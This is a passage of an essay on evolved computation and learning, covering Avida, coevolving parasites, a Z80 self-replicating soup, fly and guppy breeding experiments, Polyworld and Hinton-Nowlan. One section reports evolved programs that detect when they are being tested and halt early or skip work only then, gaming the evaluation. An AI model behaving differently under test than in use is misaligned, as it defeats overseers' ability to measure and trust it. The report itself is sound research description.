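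A rough calculation suggests why so many attempts were too few. Lenski and colleagues estimate that their ancestor program needed at least 16 mutations to perform EQU. With 26 possible instructions at each position, one particular set of 16 turns up by chance about once in 4 × 10^22 tries, while the fifty populations together tried about a billion genomes. Many different sets would work, but success would be likely only if there were tens of trillions of them.

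When simpler functions were rewarded, evolution didn't need all 16 at once. The immediate parents of the first EQU programs already performed between four and all eight of the simpler functions, with a median of seven. A single mutation then completed EQU in 19 of the 23 successful populations, and a double mutation did so in the other four. None of the simpler functions was indispensable, since each was missing from at least one of the 23 parents. The second row of the table supports this, since removing the reward for one or two functions lowered the success rate from 46 to 34 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

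The team examined one lineage instruction by instruction. The first program in it to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and blanking out any one of 35 of them made EQU fail. The program also used 22 of those 35 for simpler functions, so EQU was built partly from older functions.

Unlike in Tierra, where genomes shortened when programs got equal processor time, genomes in Avida also tended to lengthen before EQU appeared. One successful program had grown to 356 instructions. Avida genomes can grow in a single jump. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes programs that duplicated their whole genomes through a quirk of the reproduction mechanism.

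### Harmful steps on the way

The path to EQU in that lineage took 111 steps, each a generation in which the offspring differed from its parent. Forty-five of the steps raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps did little damage, but step 110 destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two individuals ever had that genome, and one more mutation in their line produced EQU.

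To test whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation at step 110, Lenski and colleagues reversed that mutation in the first program that could compute EQU, and the program lost the function. The final mutation, which produced EQU, also destroyed the program's ability to compute AND. Going by the rewards alone, the harmful mutation halved the lineage's speed. The final one multiplied it by 32 for gaining EQU and divided it by 4 for losing AND, so the two mutations together left the lineage four times as fast as before. In the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the last mutation before EQU appeared was harmful in five, and EQU depended on it in three of those.

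*Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution* (2013) followed this up by preventing harmful mutations. Art Covert, who carried it out with Lenski, Wilke and Ofria, explains in a blog post that the software replaced each harmful mutation with a neutral or beneficial one. In the long run, these protected populations did worse than ordinary ones. The team also went back through the ancestry of the winners in 50 ordinary populations and undid the harmful mutations one at a time. They found 36 that later mutations had turned to advantage, and 11 without which evolution stalled. Each population ran for 45,000 generations, so those 11 amount to about one for every 200,000 generations. According to the study's abstract, much higher or lower mutation rates reduced or removed the benefit of harmful mutations.

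So a population can sometimes cross a gap between stepping stones, but the gaps in these experiments were narrow. A program with a serious defect has only a few generations to produce a descendant that makes use of the defect.

### Parasites instead of bonuses for difficulty

Lenski and colleagues gave larger rewards for harder functions. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014), Zaman, Meyer and colleagues gave no extra reward for them. Their programs, the hosts, could obtain the resource they needed to reproduce by performing any of the nine functions. Half of the 100 populations also contained parasites. A parasite could infect a host only if they shared at least one function, and it then took 80 percent of the host's processor time. At the start, all hosts and parasites could perform only NOT.

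EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. Populations with parasites also evolved more complex functions overall. The team scored each population by the number of *nand* operations needed for each host's hardest function, averaged over the hosts. Their rank test implies that a random population with parasites would outscore a random one without about 92 percent of the time, counting ties as half. When the team removed the parasites halfway through, the hosts ended up with simpler functions than those that kept their parasites, but these populations still outscored the ones that had never had parasites about two times in three.

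Zaman and colleagues think an arms race is not a sufficient explanation. A gazelle can escape a cheetah by running faster, but the difficulty of EQU doesn't protect a host that performs it. The host is safe only from parasites that don't perform EQU. Hosts and parasites could in principle have alternated between NOT and NAND for the whole run. In fact, the first new function to appear in the hosts was usually NAND, which is as simple as NOT.

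Parasites broke the circle by keeping old functions while adding new ones. Individual parasites often performed four or five functions, while most hosts performed only one, so parasites could still exploit a host lineage that went back to a simple function. The functions that parasites did not yet perform were mostly harder.

The team tested this explanation by staging contests between single programs. They picked one host mutant that resisted the current parasite, then one parasite mutant that could infect it, and so on for up to 50 rounds. With no varied population of parasites to preserve the old functions, the hosts became no more complex than hosts without parasites. In other runs, the hosts faced parasites that could not respond to them. Hosts facing a fixed mixture of parasites saved from an earlier run beat the parasite-free ones roughly two times in three. Hosts facing a replay of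 an earlier run's changes did so roughly six times in ten. Both rates were well short of 92 percent, so much of the effect came from parasites evolving in response to their current hosts.

Single mutations that swapped one function for another were also more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites as in hosts that had evolved without them.

But the demand for complexity didn't keep rising. When hosts and parasites started out performing only EQU, the hosts first escaped the parasites by switching to simpler functions, and their average complexity fell. It then levelled off at about the level reached by populations that started from NOT. The parasites seem to maintain a certain level of complexity whether the hosts start above or below it. Complexity also couldn't have risen past EQU, the most complex of the nine available functions.

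### Copying and computing from random bytes

Both Avida experiments began with a handwritten program that could already copy itself. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, by Francesco Cicala and colleagues at Google and several universities, starts with random code. It extends the soup of *Computational Life*, which joins random programs together and runs them. The programs sometimes overwrite each other with copies of themselves.

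The 2026 soup has 524,288 programs, each a string of 32 random bytes for the Z80 processor. They occupy 32 niches, each a grid of 128 by 128 programs, and each niche has its own polynomial for the programs to evaluate. Eighteen of the polynomials are linear, such as 2*n*, ten are quadratic and four are cubic. The Z80 has no multiply instruction, so a program that computes *n*² has to use repeated addition.

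In each round, every program has a 1 in 64 chance that one of its bytes changes at random. The system then pairs programs and tests the first of each pair on three inputs between 0 and 15. If it gets all three right, the two run joined together, or interact, with a probability of

1 − 0.3*k* / 512,

where *k* is the average number of steps the program took and 512 is the most it may take. If it gets any wrong, the probability is 0.3. A correct answer therefore helps only a program that can already copy itself.

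The first successful kind of copier to emerge from the noise repeated one pair of operations, load and push, and each pair wrote two bytes into the partner. Because it had no loop, it needed all 32 of its bytes to copy 32 bytes. As these copiers spread, they displaced programs that solved tasks, and the number of solved tasks fell.

A second kind then took over, much as in the Z80 runs of *Computational Life*. It used LDIR, a block-copying instruction that takes only a few bytes to set up and run. That left most of the program free for arithmetic, and the number of solved tasks recovered and then grew further.

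The compact copier did not need the tasks in order to evolve. When Cicala and colleagues switched the tests off, LDIR copiers still took over, but more slowly, even though every selected pair then interacted. They had an advantage because a random change usually breaks a program that consists entirely of copying code, but often does no harm in a program with 28 spare bytes. So compact copying was a stepping stone in the strict sense. It spread because it tolerated errors, and the spare bytes later held code for arithmetic.

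The tests made a bigger difference when the team disabled LDIR and two related instructions. Another copier then evolved that used a loop to repeat an instruction that moves a single byte. It reliably replaced the load-and-push copiers when the tests were on, but when they were off, the replacement was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

### Why isolated populations got stuck

Programs usually interact with a neighbour, but 5 percent of the time the system draws the partner from the whole population, so code can pass from one niche to another. Without this mixing, programs solved no polynomials beyond the linear ones. Raising the mixing to 50 percent also gave worse results than 5 percent.

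The isolated niches were limited by the lack of other problems to solve first, rather than by their size. The team tested the effect of size by assigning the whole population of 524,288 programs, 32 times as many as in a niche, to a single task, and repeating this for each task. These populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest. Giving partial credit for answers close to the right one made no significant difference.

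The order of those problems also mattered. In one set of runs, all the programs worked on the same task, which changed once one of them had solved it. Programs did much worse on the quadratic and cubic tasks when the sequence began *n*, *n*², *n*³ than when it began 2*n*, *n*² + *n*, 2*n*² + *n*, an order the team had reconstructed from the ancestry of successful programs. One possible reason is that *n*², though it looks simpler on paper, can need a longer program than *n*² + *n* on a machine that has to multiply by adding in a loop. One evolved program computes *n*² by adding up *n* + 1 copies of *n*, which gives *n*² + *n*, and then subtracting *n*.

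With 64 niches and harder targets, one program evolved to compute *n*^6 + *n*² + *n* exactly, keeping only the last eight bits, as the Z80 does. It uses the nested form *n*(1 + *n*(1 + *n*^4)), so it does not need to store the separate powers. Its 32 bytes include the code for copying itself.

Still, the need to copy themselves held the programs back. In a control version, the system overwrote the second program of each interacting pair with an exact copy of the first. Programs could then use all 32 bytes for arithmetic, and only the usual random mutations introduced errors. Each version ran 2,000 times.

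| Tasks | Runs solving them, with evolved copying | Runs solving them, with hard-wired copying |
|---|---|---|
| 18 linear | Large majority | Large majority |
| 10 quadratic | About 50–60% | Over 96% on average |
| 4 cubic | 3.8–7.0% | 21.0–30.8% |

Programs that evolved their own copying reached a given solution by more varied routes, but the variety didn't produce more solutions. These results give Premise 2 some support. Copying and computing competed for the same few bytes, and someone who only wanted polynomial solvers would do better to supply the copying code than to let it evolve.

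### Programs that stop early when tested

The term 0.3*k* / 512 in the rule above penalizes computing time. A program that solves its task but never halts runs to the limit of 512 steps and interacts with a probability of 0.7. One that answers and halts after 26 steps interacts with a probability of 0.985, which gives it about 40 percent more chances to copy itself. Evolution produced programs that halted once they had the answer, and average running times fell as the penalty rose.

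In a minority of runs, programs evolved that halted early only when they were being tested. During a test, the system puts the input number into a storage location called register D. During an interaction, it puts a zero there. The input is zero in only one test out of sixteen, so a nonzero value in D is a good sign of a test, and some programs evolved to halt when they found one. Others used D to skip their copying code during tests. A copy made in a test disappears afterwards, so skipping it loses nothing and saves 32 to 46 steps. At the standard penalty for steps, this raises interaction probability by less than three percentage points, but selection still favoured lineages that did it.

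These programs did solve their polynomials. The researchers penalised execution steps to see whether programs would become more efficient, but some of the programs that evolved were efficient only during the test, because selection acted on the steps counted there. A difference in one register, present for unrelated technical reasons, was enough to make the programs behave differently in the test than outside it.

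### Who chose the problems

Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they "stacked the deck" by picking a complex function, EQU, that could be built from simpler useful ones. They answer that evolutionary theory requires this, and that EQU never evolved when the simpler functions went unrewarded. That seems right as a defence of Darwin, since nobody had claimed that complex organs appear where the intermediates are useless.

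For the question of what selection for survival would build, though, the main issue is that researchers choose what to reward. Of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU, 20 would have been harmful on balance if EQU had not been rewarded, because they damaged other functions or slowed copying. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* notes that Avida's users define both the tasks and the consequences of performing them. *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* rightly stresses that nobody sets a program's replication rate, which depends on how its genome runs in its environment. But the investigator chooses which operations that environment rewards, just as Cicala and colleagues chose the polynomials.

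The parasite experiment comes closest to survival selection, because EQU's advantage over NOT came from other organisms rather than from a bigger bonus. But the researchers wrote both the list of nine functions and the rule that a parasite must match its host's function. That rule is why hosts could escape parasites by using a function the parasites didn't.

These functions are far from general intelligence. An evolved polynomial solver gives the same answer to the same input regardless of its history, so however ingenious its code, it is still a fixed response, the second rung of the ladder. For memory and learning to evolve the same way, each step toward them would have to give programs an advantage over competitors whose fixed responses already work and take up less space.

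## When fixed responses beat learning

Premise 3 is that a fixed response usually suffices where behaviour matters at all, and that cognition has drawbacks. For learning, a single inequality covers both claims.

Suppose an animal has to choose between two foods, and the right choice is worth *b* extra offspring. Its inherited response is right with probability *p*. A learner is right with probability *q*, but the ability to learn costs it *c* offspring. On average the fixed response brings in *pb* and learning brings in *qb* − *c*, so selection favours learning when

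(*q* − *p*)*b* > *c*.

Suppose a correct response adds *b* = 10 offspring, a learner responds correctly with probability *q* = 0.95, and learning reduces offspring by *c* = 2. If the inherited response is right with probability *p* = 0.8, the learner's greater accuracy adds only 1.5 offspring, so the fixed response does better. If *p* = 0.5, it adds 4.5, so learning does better. The two do equally well at *p* = 0.75.

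So neither the cost of learning nor a fairly good inherited response is enough to rule learning out. At *p* = 0.8, doubling the stakes to *b* = 20 would raise the gain from learning to 3 and reverse the result.

### Too stable or too erratic

Both probabilities depend on how predictable the world is. If the same food has been the good one for thousands of generations, selection has had time to build a preference for it into the genome, and *p* is close to 1. If the good food changes from one generation to the next, an inherited preference is right about half the time.

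For a learner, what matters is change within its own life. Suppose it always picks the food that was good last time. It then goes wrong whenever the good food has just switched, so *q* is 1 minus the chance of a switch between one choice and the next. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 2 as before:

| World | *p* | *q* | Gain from learning | Selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same food stays good for thousands of generations | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.2 | Fixed response |
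| The good food changes between generations, and before 1 choice in 20 within a life | 0.5 | 0.95 | 4.5 | Learning |
| The good food changes before 2 choices in 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Fixed response |

In the most erratic of these worlds, the learner still chooses better than its rival, but not by enough to offset the burden of learning. In the models of *Choosing Fitness-Enhancing Innovations Can Be Detrimental under Fluctuating Environments*, the agents that best judge the effects of their actions in the current environment can even lose to less accurate ones, because they adapt to current conditions rather than to the long-term average. Something similar might explain why, in *The quick are the dead*, a study of wild pheasants, the birds that were slow to reverse a learned association survived longer. That is only a correlation, and many other things could produce it.

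*Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) describes a consensus among theorists that the predictability and timescale of change largely determine when learning evolves. It also explains that this is hard to check by comparing living species, because researchers have to guess what changes the species' ancestors faced. Evolving animals in the laboratory avoids this problem because the experimenter controls the changes.

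### Flies that evolved to learn, and flies that didn't

Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, wrote that there were "few hard facts about how learning evolves", so they evolved fruit flies to find some. Dunlap-Lehtilä's doctoral dissertation, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (2009), outlines the work. Over 30 generations, the experiment varied the reliability of experience, meaning how well a fly's past predicted the best choice now, and the fixity of the best action, meaning how constant that choice was. Depending on the combination of these two variables, the flies evolved either learning or non-learning.

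This follows from the inequality, because fixity determines *p* and reliability determines *q*. When experience is right 80 percent of the time and *p* = 0.5, using it adds 3 offspring, more than the 2 lost to learning. At *p* = 0.7 it adds only 1, so a fixed response does better.

In a further experiment, Dunlap-Lehtilä made either smells or colours the more reliable guide. After 40 generations, flies learned better about whichever cue had been more reliable in their world. So each kind of problem seems to have its own *p* and *q*, and knowing how varied an animal's life is may not be enough to predict whether it learns.

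In *Species differences in learning about gustatory and visual stimuli*, Burns and Saltz (2024) compared a fly that eats many kinds of fruit across much of the world with a close relative that lives almost entirely on one toxic fruit in the Seychelles. They added quinine, a bitter substance that flies dislike, to one of two foods. The specialist later avoided that food and the generalist showed no sign of having learned anything, though one might expect the generalist to be the learner. With visual patterns, the specialist learned in the wrong direction and came to prefer the pattern that had accompanied the quinine. Earlier work had found that both species can learn to avoid a smell paired with an electric shock.

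### A constant world in which learning still paid

A world where the right answer never changes does not always favour fixed responses. Mery and Kawecki (2004) found this in an experiment over 47 generations, reported in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*.

In each generation, 150 flies from each population could lay eggs on an orange jelly or a pineapple jelly during three periods of three hours. The experimenters always bred the next generation from eggs on the orange jelly in some populations, and from eggs on the pineapple jelly in the others. For half of the populations, the jelly not used for breeding contained quinine during the first period, at a dose that kills fly larvae. The quinine was gone by the third period, which supplied nearly all the eggs for the next generation. A fly that remembered which jelly had contained quinine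 would lay more of its eggs on the jelly used for breeding.

The original flies showed no detectable response to this training. By generation 46, the populations that had received the hint responded to it, and the others still didn't. (There were fewer populations left to compare by then, because an accidental insecticide poisoning had destroyed 14 of 39.)

Learning was useful because the inherited preference was still weak. Without training, the surviving populations that had evolved with the hint and with pineapple as the right answer laid only 45 to 52 percent of their eggs on pineapple, so *p* was about one half even after nearly fifty generations in a constant world. Mery and Kawecki expect the advantage of learning to disappear if the inherited preference ever approaches 100 percent, but the preference was evolving more slowly by then, and they suspect it might never get that high.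 So *p* depends on how far the preference has evolved as well as on how stable the world is.

Learning can affect how far evolution gets. Populations bred from orange evolved a weaker inherited preference for orange if they could learn. One likely reason is that a good learner lays its eggs in the right place even when its inherited preference is poor, which weakens selection on that preference. With pineapple, the chance to learn instead strengthened the inherited preference, which is harder to explain.

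### What learning and brains cost

In 2003, Mery and Kawecki looked for disadvantages of learning in fly populations they had bred to learn from quinine on either fruit. The better learners' larvae competed less well. Larvae don't lay eggs, so this disadvantage came before the flies could use the ability, and it would have affected even flies that never needed it. According to the review of such experiments in *The quick are the dead*, flies bred for better learning also lived shorter lives, and flies bred for better long-term memory coped less well with drying out.

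But the drawbacks of learning aren't always large. *What are the costs of learning?* reports on parasitic wasps bred to learn quickly. They lived as long as ordinary wasps, had as much fat, and produced as many eggs. The only hint of a drawback was that their learning ability declined once the breeders stopped selecting for it.

Experiments on guppies measured the overall disadvantage of a bigger brain. *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) defends an experiment in which the team bred guppies for large or small brains. Weighing a guppy's brain means killing the fish, so the team let each pair breed first, then weighed the parents' brains to decide which offspring to keep. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* explains that they started with three groups of 75 pairs and took one large-brained and one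 small-brained line from each, choosing the quarter of pairs with the largest or smallest brains for their body length. After two generations, the lines differed by 9 percent in relative brain size, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*.

For the learning test, the team put a card with two symbols at one side of a fish's tank and a card with four at the other, and always left food beside the same number. Then they showed the cards without food and noted which side the fish swam to first. Females from the large-brained lines did better (*P* = 0.006). Large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer offspring, and having fewer offspring is a disadvantage under natural selection.

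The biologists Healy and Rowe objected that the large-brained fish might have been hungrier, or might already have preferred one of the numbers. Kotrschal and colleagues reply that every fish ate every day, that a separate test of 24 fish found no difference in willingness to feed, and that untrained fish from the same lines showed no significant difference in preference (*P* = 0.192). These results make the objections less likely but don't rule them out. A test of 24 fish can easily miss a modest difference, and a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another don't prove that the groups differ. A later experiment, reported in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014), provides stronger evidence. It used a female as the reward instead of food, and large-brained males learned the way through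 a maze faster.

Large-brained guppies also survived better around predators, so the same brain could be a disadvantage in a safe tank and an advantage in a dangerous stream. The researchers in the breeding experiment picked the large-brained fish themselves, so their result shows roughly what kind of disadvantage comes with a bigger brain, but not how often natural selection would favor one anyway.

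In software, the programmer decides what an agent gives up to learn. In *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, agents give up time, because they can't forage while they are learning. Learning still persisted under a wide range of conditions, but the modellers had to help it evolve. An agent with a random network gains nothing from practice at first, so selection tends to cut the practice period to zero before the network is good enough to benefit. The modellers therefore fixed the number of practice episodes at 20 for the first 10,000 generations and only then let it evolve. This supports premise 3, because the inequality compares a competent learner with a fixed response, while evolution has to start from an incompetent learner.

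### Solving problems by moving

A fixed response can also be right more often than one would think. Nolfi (2002), in *Power and Limits of Reactive Agents*, studies agents that have no internal state and act only on their current sensor readings. These agents can solve fairly complex tasks because, by moving, they partly control what they sense next.

A small robot with short-range sensors could use fixed rules to stay beside posts and keep away from walls, even though a post and a wall can give the same readings head-on. No single response to that ambiguous reading is right for both, but the robot can turn slightly left and respond to what it senses next. Next to a wall, the turn brings more of the wall into range, and another rule drives the robot away. Next to a post, the turn shifts the post to the robot's right, and another rule turns the robot back, so it keeps swinging back and forth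 beside the post. An observer might say that the robot has recognised the post, but it is only following a few rules that keep it there.

An agent can also use its position in place of memory. Suppose a light at the entrance of a corridor shows which way to turn at the far end. A robot without memory can steer towards the lit side and then follow that wall. When it reaches the junction, it can choose its turn based on which wall it is touching.

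The trick stops working if an experimenter picks the robot up halfway through its run and puts it down in the middle of the corridor. Seeing the light changed nothing inside the robot, so the information is lost. A reactive agent fails in the same way whenever two situations look identical but call for different actions, and no movement it can make would tell them apart. The agent then needs some internal state, though perhaps not much. Nolfi argues that there are many cases between purely reactive agents and agents that represent the world internally. Some agents, for example, store only their own earlier actions, which can indirectly carry information about their surroundings.

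Izquierdo-Torres and a colleague found that a reactive controller could handle tasks that seem to require internal state, such as orienting by sight when the visual input is inverted. They attributed this to the agent's recent interactions with its environment.

Moving cleverly raises *p* in the inequality without requiring learning, but it works only where the useful regularities last. Posts stay thin and walls stay long from one generation to the next, so evolution can build rules around them. If food lay beside posts in one generation and beside walls in the next, the swinging robot would be in the wrong place half the time. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2019) evolved learning in Avida under roughly such conditions, but only rarely, because flexible strategies without learning often did nearly as well.

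### Polyworld and its cannibals

Nolfi asked what a given kind of agent can do. Larry Yaeger, then at Apple, built a simulated world called Polyworld to see what agents would do if they had vision, a brain that could learn, and no task except survival. *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior* (Yaeger, 1994) describes Polyworld and what evolved there.

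Polyworld is a flat plane where food grows and organisms, drawn as simple coloured shapes, move about. The program draws the scene from each organism's point of view and feeds one row of the picture into that organism's neural network. The network also receives the organism's energy level and a random number. Its outputs control seven actions: eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, widening or narrowing the field of view, and lighting up part of the body. If two organisms overlap and both are trying to mate, they produce a child with a mixture of their genes. An organism that dies turns into food.

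The genes specify how many neurons the brain has and how densely groups of them connect, but not the strength of each connection. Strengths start out random and change through Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together. The genes also set a learning rate for each pair of groups. This rate can evolve to zero, which leaves the connections as they were at birth, or to a higher value, which lets experience change them more.

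Everything in Polyworld uses energy, including every neuron and connection, so cognition does too, as premise 3 requires. But the amount depends on the size of the brain, so a network that learns uses no more energy than one of the same size that doesn't.

Selection is mostly for survival. While a population can't sustain itself, the program may add organisms, some of them bred from those that score well on a formula that rewards eating, mating, moving and living a full lifespan. Once births sustain the population, the program stops using the formula.

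In Yaeger's early simulations, organisms succeeded without using vision, although he had assumed that evolution would almost certainly make use of it. In one undemanding world, the successful organisms ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate, and bumped into enough food and partners to keep going. Others ran around the edge of the world, where they met one another and fed on those that had died along the way. When Yaeger made the edges deadly, organisms evolved to spin in tight turns, which kept them off the edges but still let them cover enough ground.

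Yaeger calls the best-known species the "indolent cannibals". They hardly moved away from their parents and offspring. They mated with, fought and killed one another, and ate the dead.

Cannibals were most common in simulations where parents did not have to give their children any energy. Each newborn instead started with energy that the simulation created from nothing. If a newborn had 50 units, and mating, killing the child and eating it used 10, the adults gained 40 units each time. An attack reduced the victim's health but left most of its food value, so the attacker could still eat most of that energy. Under these rules, organisms could produce food by breeding, and looking for plants was a waste of effort.

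Yaeger then required parents to supply their children's energy from their own. In the example, the same adults would now lose 10 units on each child. Eating relatives could only recycle energy the family already had, and every action used some of it. The behaviour then appeared only in occasional bursts near the corners of the world, where organisms that steered badly tended to collect.

The species benefited from staying put mainly because it had a constant supply of mates. Food mattered less, since the same kind of species still appeared when Yaeger removed the food that dead organisms normally leave behind. An organism in a heap of relatives is already touching a partner, so it doesn't have to search for one. The constant supply of mates also explains why crowds still formed in the corners after the rule about energy had changed.

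None of these four ways of life needed eyesight, let alone learning. They illustrate premise 3 well. In those worlds a crude rule was right often enough, and a better brain would mainly have used more energy.

Other simulations went further. Some organisms sped up when they saw something, and some fled or fought back when attacked. A few slowed down to graze when they reached food. In the most recent simulation that Yaeger reports, tens or hundreds of organisms sought out food by sight and circled it, or followed one another in small swarms. The rules of the world don't entirely account for this, since foraging and following appeared only after Yaeger had replaced the original fully connected brains with ones whose layout could evolve. Going by the behaviour alone, all of it could still be fixed responses. Yaeger had not yet analysed the networks of the swarming organisms, so nobody could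 say what part learning played. (Yaeger later used Polyworld to study how neural complexity increases over evolution.)

Premise 3 is true of Yaeger's early worlds, where food and mates were easy to run into, and of any world where the inherited response leaves little to improve or experience is unreliable. It is not true in general, because learning does not do more harm than good in every world. Under a different pattern of change, Dunlap and Stephens's flies evolved to learn in only 30 generations.

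## Which forms of learning, memory and social behaviour have evolved in simulations

Fruit flies are born with brains that can learn, so experiments on them can show when selection favours learning but not how learning began. Simulated organisms can start without that ability, or even without any behaviour. In the best-known simulation in this area, however, the organisms could learn from the start, because the aim was to find out how learning affects their evolution.

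### How learning can guide evolution

In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested that learning could steer evolution even though offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. Hinton and Nowlan tested this idea on a deliberately extreme case in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987).

The simulated organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. A gene comes in three forms: 1 includes the connection, 0 leaves it out, and ? adds a switch that the organism sets itself. Of the 2^20 (about a million) possible networks, only one is useful. The rest are equally bad, so a network with 19 correct connections is no better than one with none.

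At the start, about half the genes are "?", a quarter are right and a quarter are wrong. Each organism gets 1,000 trials in its life. On every trial it sets its "?" switches at random, and if it finds the good network, it keeps it.

An organism with even one wrong gene can never find the answer, because it has no switch at that position to correct. Each gene has a 3 in 4 chance of not being wrong, so only 0.75^20 of organisms, or about 3 in 1,000, could learn the answer. Most of those fail too, because they have 13 switches on average and so 8,192 combinations to search in 1,000 trials. Allowing for the spread in the number of switches, about one in 1,800 organisms in the first generation finds the answer during its life. Without learning, a random genome has a one in a million chance of containing it. The 1,000 trials therefore make an organism nearly 600 times as likely to succeed, which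 fits Hinton and Nowlan's conclusion that a learning trial can help the search almost as much as a new organism.

Selection also needs partial successes to improve on. In the simulation, fitness is 20 for an organism born with the good network and 1 for an organism that never finds it. An organism that finds the network by learning scores between the two, and its score is higher the more trials it has left at that point.

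| Switches, with all other genes right | Combinations to search | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.01 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 |

Every switch that mutation or mating replaces with a correct gene halves the search. This turns the isolated spike in fitness into a hill that evolution can climb. As Houghton (2024) explains in *Cooperation as well as learning*, learning gives value to a partial set of the required genes, which would otherwise be useless.

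With learning, the population solved the problem after producing far fewer than a million organisms, but without learning it never did. Sexual reproduction was part of the difficulty, because an organism that happened to have all 20 genes right would mate with one that didn't, and the combination would probably break up. Hinton and Nowlan point out that such an organism leaves, on average, fewer than one equally good offspring without learning and more than one with it.

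Evolution didn't replace the last five switches with correct genes, though, because doing so raises fitness by only 3 percent, so selection hardly acts on them. Something similar may have happened to Mery and Kawecki's flies, whose inherited preference for orange evolved less when they could learn. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) reports that selection among individuals doesn't optimise the model's learning parameter either.

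These organisms are on the lifetime-learning rung of the ladder only because Hinton and Nowlan built in the ability to learn. They also had to assume, as they say in a footnote, that an organism recognises the good network when it finds it. The fitness rule is purely a task reward. The model bears on premise 2, that simple replicators are easier for evolution to find than complex ones, because a lineage that can already learn may reach abilities that a lineage with fixed responses could find only by luck. Learning helps less where useful intermediate steps already exist, as they did when Lenski and colleagues rewarded simple functions in Avida.

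### Memory on a trail

Memory has evolved in Avida. Grabowski (2009), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Memory Use in Navigation*, began with programs in a world modelled on a bacterium's surroundings, where the level of an attractive chemical rises towards a peak. A program that senses only the current level has to compare it with the previous reading to tell whether it is heading up or down. Programs evolved to climb towards the peak even when they had to store the previous reading themselves, which takes about the smallest memory possible.

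Grabowski then put each program alone on a trail of food, with signs at the turns. If left and right turns had different signs, a fixed response to each sign was enough. On "cue-once" trails, only the first sign showed a direction, and every later sign meant "same again". The later signs were identical on left-turning and right-turning trails, so the program had to remember the direction, one bit of information, for the rest of its life. On a third kind of trail, the direction changed now and then, and the program had to update the bit. Programs evolved that could follow both the cue-once trails and the changing ones. They are on the memory rung because they inherit the rule that connects the earlier sign to the later turn, rather than learn it.

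One population out of 50 evolved a program that counted its steps, which its trails didn't seem to require. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior* (Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues, 2013) describes this program, which evolved on the simplest trails, those that turned only left or only right. Each step along the trail doubled a program's bonus, unless a step into an empty cell cancelled it. A program can't see ahead, so the researchers thought the best it could do was to walk one cell off the end and stop. This program did that on left-turning trails. On right-turning trails, it counted its steps, turned back at the end without stepping off, and kept the whole bonus.

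Nobody had selected for counting, and the team was surprised to find it. The program had a rather clever memory, but used it to follow a brittle inherited rule, with a count fitted to the two right-turning trails on which its lineage had evolved. When the researchers lengthened one of those trails, the program turned back too soon. On a new left-turning trail it went the wrong way at the first turn, and on a long new right-turning trail it reached the end but failed to reproduce.

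### Learning what a sign means

In the experiments of Pontes and colleagues, each cell where the trail turned held a number, and at every birth the system picked new random numbers between 1 and 100 for "left" and "right". Because 37 might mean left for a program and right for its offspring, a genome couldn't encode what the number meant, and each program had to learn the numbers during its own lifetime.

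The ancestor could only reproduce, and the rest of its genome was blank. A program's score was the number of new food cells it visited minus the number of steps it took into empty cells, divided by the trail's length. The score set how fast the program's offspring ran, so the simulation directly rewarded the task of following the trail.

The team used four sets of trails that differed in how predictably they began, and evolved 50 populations on each.

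| Start of the trail | Populations that finished it | By learning | Without learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn always right | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| First turn left, second right | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Number of cells before the first turn predicts the first two turns | 23 | 3 | 20 |
| First two turns random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the populations that finished used what the team calls error recovery. Such a program might turn right at every sign, then step back and go left if that takes it off the trail. It repeats this mistake at every left turn for the rest of its life but still scores about 80 percent. A learner makes the mistake once, stores the number it misread and follows the rest of the trail without error, scoring 97 to 99 percent.

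No program got past the first turn on the trails in the last row of the table, although these offered the same opportunity to learn as the others. Their signs changed between generations but stayed reliable within a life, which in theory should favour learning. The other trails also had a predictable beginning, on which programs could evolve to move, read the current cell, tell signs apart and back out of an empty cell. Learning needed those habits to build on. In these runs, fixed responses came first and learning used them as parts, whereas Premise 3 sets fixed responses against cognition.

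Pontes and colleagues traced 21 lineages that ended in learning. All of them first evolved movement, then sensing, then navigation by reflex. Some early programs only moved back and forth, while others had the first turns of the trails written into their genomes and got lost after that. The step from error recovery to learning always took a single generation. In one lineage, one mutation raised the score from 81 to 98 percent by making the program store the current sign's number after it had recovered from a mistake. The code for storing numbers had been in the genome for many generations without improving the score, so it had persisted by chance rather than through selection.

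Error recovery also supplied a learning signal, which Hinton and Nowlan had to assume. These programs couldn't sense their own scores, but they had evolved to back away from empty cells, and the learning code used that reaction as a sign that something had gone wrong.

Whether this counts as lifetime learning or only as memory is debatable. The program inherits a rule to store the number that led to a wrong turn and to turn the other way when that number reappears. All it acquires is which of two numbers means which turn, which is about as simple as learning gets. Still, it just qualifies as lifetime learning, because the genome doesn't specify what the number means, the program's choices improve with its own experience, and its offspring start from scratch.

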